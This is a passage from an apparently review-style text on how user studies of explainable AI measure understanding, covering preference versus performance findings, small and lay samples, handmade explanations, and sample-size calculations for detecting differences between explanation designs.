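The preference studies do not show whether people would also perform better with the explanations they like. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and it was wrong for 6 of the 24 plates. It explained its judgment with either photographs of four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

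In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This was a proxy task, meaning that it stood in for the work people would actually do with the system. In the second experiment, 102 people made their own decisions about the food after seeing the AI's recommendation. Of these, 65 saw explanations, and each of them used both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting: similar plates | Predicting: ingredients | Deciding: similar plates | Deciding: ingredients |
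|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. The second group also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they were significantly worse at overruling its mistakes with that explanation (p = 0.01). A designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the explanation with which people overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

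Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the ingredient lists required more thought than the similar plates. People who had to predict the AI's decisions could not avoid that effort, so they preferred the plates. People making their own decisions could skip the reasoning and accept the recommendation, perhaps because they were impressed that the AI seemed to recognize ingredients. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

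The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. But the differences in trust were only 0.15 and 0.24 points, and the wording of the explanations changed slightly between the two tasks. Ratings did sometimes match performance. When people made their own decisions, they rated the AI as more trustworthy and helpful with explanations than without them, and they also answered more questions correctly (74% compared with 68%). However, ratings were not higher for the explanation that was better for catching errors.

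### Later evidence

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found a similar split. Explanations tended to increase people's ratings of their own understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding. In the plant experiment by Saribatur and colleagues, by contrast, some explanations improved accuracy without changing usefulness ratings.

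*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up for agents that act over many steps. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people each answered four questions for each kind of explanation. In each question, they saw a scene with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four.

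| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Text stating its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%. People also rated how easy it was to identify the goals and how well they understood each explanation, and neither rating correlated with their accuracy for any of the four. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a score based on four questions depends heavily on luck, which makes a real correlation harder to detect.

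Confidence in individual answers was more informative, but only for the best explanation, the video. With the video, people were right more often when they felt more confident. With the text stating the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. Confidence may therefore be a useful guide to accuracy only when an explanation contains the information people need.

Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings can depend on who answers and how researchers phrase the questions. They also criticize researchers for adopting Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without a grounding in survey design. They still consider ratings useful for learning what people prefer.

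### What ratings can measure that tests miss

In most tests, people have to look at the explanation, and researchers often pay them to do so. At work, they can ignore it. A nurse who finds the robot's twelve-action list tedious may approve plans without reading it, even if people in a laboratory did well with the same list. Buçinca and colleagues note that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to a system and its explanations. This is a plausible argument for collecting ratings, but the studies above did not test it by following people who were free to stop reading.

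Ratings can also show effort that test scores don't measure. In the food experiment, people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both explanations (64%), but rated the ingredient lists as significantly more mentally demanding. Response time could show some of this effort, but Gyevnar and Towers call it a very noisy measure, and distraction can also lengthen it.

People can also report what they wanted to know. Hoffman and colleagues offer a checklist on which users tick their reasons for asking for an explanation, such as being surprised by the AI or wanting to know what it will do next. A wrong answer on a test shows that someone lacks information, but often doesn't show what they wanted to know.

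### When a test score misleads

People can predict an agent's behavior correctly without learning anything from its explanation. In the food experiment, participants saw the true fat content before predicting the AI's decision. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, above the participants' average of 64%.

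Common sense can also favor some answers over others. When Towers and colleagues told people only the agent's next action, 144 of the 400 answers were that it was trying to survive, and 86 were that it was trying to lose a life. Someone who always answers "survive" will seem to understand the agent whenever it has a sensible goal. Including an agent whose goal is to lose a life exposes this habit, which is one reason to test people on strange behavior as well as normal behavior.

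Another remedy is to measure how well people predict before they see any explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) did this and used the change in accuracy to measure how much the explanation helped. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the explanation accounts for at most 5 percentage points, and some of that gain may come from practice. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend asking people to justify each prediction and rate their confidence in it, which helps identify those who were right for the wrong reason.

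Error-finding tests have a different weakness. Which explanation works best can depend on the kind of error researchers plant, as with the two mistakes in the hospital robot's plan. In one of the food questions, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photographs could see the mistake. If the AI had recognized the churros but misjudged the size of the portion, the photographs of similar plates might not have helped. The advantage of the photographs may apply only to mistakes in recognizing food.

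Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Khanna and colleagues used bugs that their game agent had made by itself, but they exaggerated the subtle ones. No study seems to have tested directly whether people who find planted errors in a plan also find natural ones. Researchers could test this by mixing real planning failures, left as subtle as they were, with planted errors of the same kinds. If an explanation helped people find only the planted errors, its test score would be a poor measure of how safe it is to use.

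## Tasks, participants and statistics behind the results

Like the planted errors, the tasks, participants and sample sizes in these experiments limit how far the results apply to work with a real planner.

| Study | Domain | Length of plan or task | Participants | What varied | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Tank game | 14 single moves | 124 students | Reward bars and saliency maps | Prediction, description, workload |
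| Madumal and colleagues | Simplified StarCraft II | 8 single moves | 120 crowdworkers | Kind and detail of explanation | Prediction, ratings |
| Verma and colleagues | Zelda-like game | 13 keystrokes in one case | 108 crowdworkers, 84 analyzed | Keystrokes or capabilities | Choice of sequence, time |
| Sanneman and colleagues | Grid squares and colors | One route per map | 98 people from Prolific, 90 analyzed | Complexity and accuracy of heat maps | Ranking, route choice, workload |
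| *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, second study | Damaged building | One route on each of 12 maps | 27 people aged 19 to 31 | Kind of explanation | Judgments of plans |
| Wright and colleagues | Simulated convoy | 18 detours in three missions | 120 people in two experiments | Reasons and age of reports | Acceptance, trust, workload |
| Khanna and colleagues | Strategy game | Diagrams of two decisions | 65 game players | Review procedure | Bugs found |
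| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | Questions answered on the web | Eight finished tasks | 12 technology workers | Requirements linked to the trace | Error finding, time, confidence |
| Das and colleagues, robot failures | Simulated kitchen robot | 18 single failures | 80 crowdworkers, 70 analyzed | Content of explanation | Choice of cause and fix |
| Eifler and colleagues | Deliveries, a parent's afternoon, Mars rover | Up to 30 minutes of replanning | 100 per setting | Access to explanations of conflicts | Quality of plans |
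| Chen and colleagues | Robot moving balls | Eight plans, with 10 steps in a published example | 30 people from Prolific | Planner, explanation, revision | Acceptance, trust |
| He and colleagues | Everyday tasks | Six plans with up to three levels of steps | 248 people | Control over planning and execution | Trust, results |

### Small problems and short plans

Many of these plans take less than a minute to read. The robot that moves balls has only three kinds of action: move, pick up and drop. A person can learn all its rules in a few minutes and check a plan by following it in their head. In the earthquake experiment by Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, the ten scenarios had 36 actions in total, an average of 3.6 each.

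Current agents take many more steps. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed in 2026, an agent typically took 59 actions. If each action took 12 words to describe, the list would take about three minutes to read at 240 words a minute, compared with half a minute for a ten-step plan. A faulty line would also be one of 59 instead of one of ten, and a busy reader might never reach it.

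Short plans mainly make the results in which extra detail seemed harmless less certain. People judged routes well even when the robot listed every difference between the maps, but those lists were short. Reported workload also did not rise when the convoy agent gave longer reasons. Both results may hold only when people can comfortably read everything they are shown. The errors that people missed in web-browsing traces are better evidence about current agents, because those traces came from a working system.

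### Why researchers use simple tasks

In a simple task, researchers can tell for certain whether a participant judged a plan correctly, because a program can find the shortest plan for moving the balls. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used more realistic tasks and lost some of this certainty. Three people noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and they wanted to use different figures (the average, the highest and the weekend price). One of them also got only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. In the next study, the researchers realized only after it began that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer to some of their questions.

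Simple tasks also give everyone the same decisions to think about. Anderson and colleagues built the tank game because people who watch full-scale strategy games focus on different things and notice different decisions, so a researcher can't ask them all about the same event. The tank game stopped at 14 fixed points. The researchers chose these points so that every kind of object appeared at least once and some maps had the same objects with different health.

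A third advantage is that researchers can control the explanation. Sanneman and colleagues knew the true reward of every square, so they could make two heat maps that were equally complex but differed in accuracy. They could not have done this with an agent whose goals they had to guess.

These are good reasons to use simple rules, but they don't require short plans. A program can check a sixty-step plan for moving balls as reliably as a ten-step one. Researchers could plant the same fault in plans of 10, 30 and 60 steps and explain each plan at two levels of detail. If detail helped less in longer plans, the existing results would overstate its benefit for current agents.

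### Students, crowdworkers and low stakes

The participants in the table are typical of the field. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies of AI explanations. In 69% of them, the intended users were all laypeople, and in 6% they were all experts in the subject, such as doctors or lawyers. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) breaks down what appear to be the same papers by method, and 87% of the quantitative studies were aimed at lay users. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, found that at least 62% of studies used laypeople and 9% used experts in the subject.

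Participants also had little to lose. Sanneman and colleagues paid $7 or $10 for a survey and gave the best performers a $20 bonus. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, participants who played the commander earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $10, depending on their score. These bonuses gave people a reason to try, but sending the robot the wrong way would not hurt anyone.

Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about when they check its work. Participants said they checked more carefully when the work was important, and less when they were in a hurry or the AI had already done well several times.

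If people behave as they described, an experiment could overestimate or underestimate the share of faulty plans people accept in real work. The high trust in flawed plans that He and colleagues found is especially uncertain because participants were exchanging imaginary money. They might have read the currency plan more carefully if the money had been their own savings, or not at all if they had already used the agent successfully for a month. Comparisons between two explanations are more reliable than the acceptance rates, since both groups had the same stakes. Even the comparisons could change if people with more to lose read the long version and everyone else skips it.

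Using novices is reasonable when the system is for novices. Many people who use a household robot or a web-browsing agent will know nothing about planning, and a randomized experiment on crowdworkers can fairly compare two explanations for people like them. Applying the results to everyone is a problem, and Peters and Carman found that 68% of the papers drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general. Their standard was strict, and a paper counted if it had a single unqualified sentence such as "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations".

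Researchers may also not know how inexperienced their participants are. Of the 152 papers that presented their participants as laypeople, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked about a technical background, so some of these participants could have been programmers.

### Do experts use detail differently?

The effect of extra detail probably depends on what participants already know. If an explanation says that the hospital robot will put a chilled medicine on its open tray, a pharmacist may think of the temperature at once, while a new porter could see nothing wrong. The detail would then help the pharmacist find the error but only give the porter more to read. Researchers who tested only porters would conclude that detail doesn't help.

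Direct evidence is scarce. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) proposes that differences in users' knowledge explain many of the conflicting results about AI explanations. It cites one supporting study, which compared subject experts with crowdworkers, and recommends repeating earlier studies with different groups. For agents that act over many steps, *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) describes a test with seven developers and seven users of learning agents. With groups that small, a difference between developers and users would need a Cohen's d of about 1.6, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect, to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

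None of the experiments in the table gave experts and novices the same plan at several levels of detail. Van de Merwe and colleagues tested professional ship navigators but no novices. Blom and colleagues found that five people with a defense background liked much the same explanations as crowdworkers did, but their study measured preferences.

Part of the reason is that experts are hard to recruit. Studies of AI explanations in healthcare had 34.5 participants on average, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). Only 9 of the 116 participant groups knew about both the subject and machine learning. Rong and colleagues cite a review of 73 sources in which most expert studies had only five to ten experts.

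Experts at work also do more than judge finished plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers supervise coding agents in their own jobs. Before the agent starts, they often set it up to avoid mistakes they expect. They then revise its plan with it and suggest solutions. Someone who helped write a plan knows what should be in it, so they may need less explanation to notice a missing step, but they may also be less critical of their own work. Most of the experiments in the table gave people a finished plan or result to judge, so they provide little evidence about either possibility. None of them followed people who work with a robot in a hospital or warehouse.

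### One session with a new system

The two surveys by Sanneman and colleagues took 19.5 and 28 minutes on average. The first two studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues each took participants an hour. The tank game and the bug-finding experiment by Khanna and colleagues were unusually long, at about two hours.

A single session may be too short to change trust, as Madumal and colleagues suggested after finding no significant difference. Testing in a single session also limits the workload results, because a display that takes effort to read in the first half hour may become easy with practice.

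The amount of detail people need could also change over time. Participants in the first web-browsing study expected that with more use they would learn what the agent could do and where to check it. If they were right, a long explanation would be most useful in the first few days. But people may also stop checking because nothing has gone wrong yet. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks, plant an occasional error and record which details people open.

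### Handmade explanations and unequal preparation

Many of the tested explanations were better than a system would have produced by itself. Chen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, so every verdict on a plan was correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary. When the agent had taken a screenshot before the page loaded, or quoted text without scrolling down to it, the researchers took a proper screenshot themselves. This gave participants clearer evidence than the real system would have, which could have raised the error-finding rates for all three summaries.

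Handmade explanations show what a good explanation can do, which is useful to know before building a program to write one, but they don't show what explanations users will get from that program. The heat maps and the Zelda descriptions are better evidence of that, because programs produced both. For most automatic methods, there is no evidence from users. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted 238 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, and only 55 of them tested their method on people.

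Some experiments also prepared their groups differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test with three agents that play the video game Amidar. People who would see explanations had about 15 minutes of extra training with many examples, while the others had less than five minutes of training. If the explanation group predicted the agents better, the cause could be the explanations or the extra time spent on examples. The researchers also tested people in groups of up to four, all in the same condition, so one person's good question could have helped the whole group.

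Several results in the table have a similar weakness. In the Zelda game, the group that did better also had shorter answers to choose from. In the bug-finding experiment, the group that did better also had more questions and more time. People who read explanations of the ball-moving plans had already seen the verdict.

In *HANSEL* (2026), fourteen people checked web agents' answers, sometimes with interactive evidence and sometimes with an ordinary answer and its source links. This comparison is cleaner because both versions showed the agent's actions step by step, so access to that record could not explain a difference between them.

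### How many people a test needs

Suppose 70% of people judge a plan correctly with a short explanation and 80% do so with a long one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives

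n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290,

or 580 people in all. With 30 people per group, a common size in these experiments, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 15%.

The formula assumes that each person gives one answer. Several answers per person help, but less than the same number of answers from different people, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right. If r is the correlation between two answers from the same person, k answers are worth about

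k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With 14 answers and a correlation of 0.1, each person counts as about six, and about 48 people per group would be enough. With a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to about 100. The tank game had 14 predictions per person and about 31 people per group, so it could have missed a ten-point difference in either case.

A study also needs fewer people if each person sees both explanations. If 15% of people succeed only with the long version and 5% only with the short one, about 155 people giving one answer per version are enough. The last web-browsing study had 12 people, who each gave four answers per interface, for a total of 48 per interface. Reliably detecting its gap in accuracy, 73% against 77%, would take about 1,800 independent judgments per interface.

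Small samples can miss real differences, which makes findings of no difference less reliable, such as the similar predictions from abstract and detailed explanations in StarCraft II. They can also exaggerate the differences that are found. In a simple comparison of two groups of 15, a result can reach p < 0.05 only if the observed Cohen's d is at least 0.75, so if the true effect is 0.4, every significant result will overstate it. The large effects in the cooking game and the robot-failure experiment by Das and colleagues came from groups of about this size, so the true effects may well be smaller.

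Other studies in the field rarely have much larger samples. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, which averaged 95 participants each, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. Among studies of learning agents, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested 116 people from university mailing lists, and a pilot study in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had nine participants.

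Few researchers report a calculation like the one above. Peters and Carman found no power analysis in 111 of 126 quantitative papers. Papers that gave any reason for their sample size tended to have larger samples (p = 0.009). That doesn't show that planning leads to bigger studies, since researchers with more money may find it easier both to plan and to recruit more participants.

For simple online tasks, a large enough sample is not extremely expensive. At the $7 that Sanneman and colleagues paid for their shorter survey, 580 people would cost $4,060 before bonuses and fees. Finding 580 pharmacists or ship's navigators would be much harder, so experiments with experts will probably need many judgments from each person.
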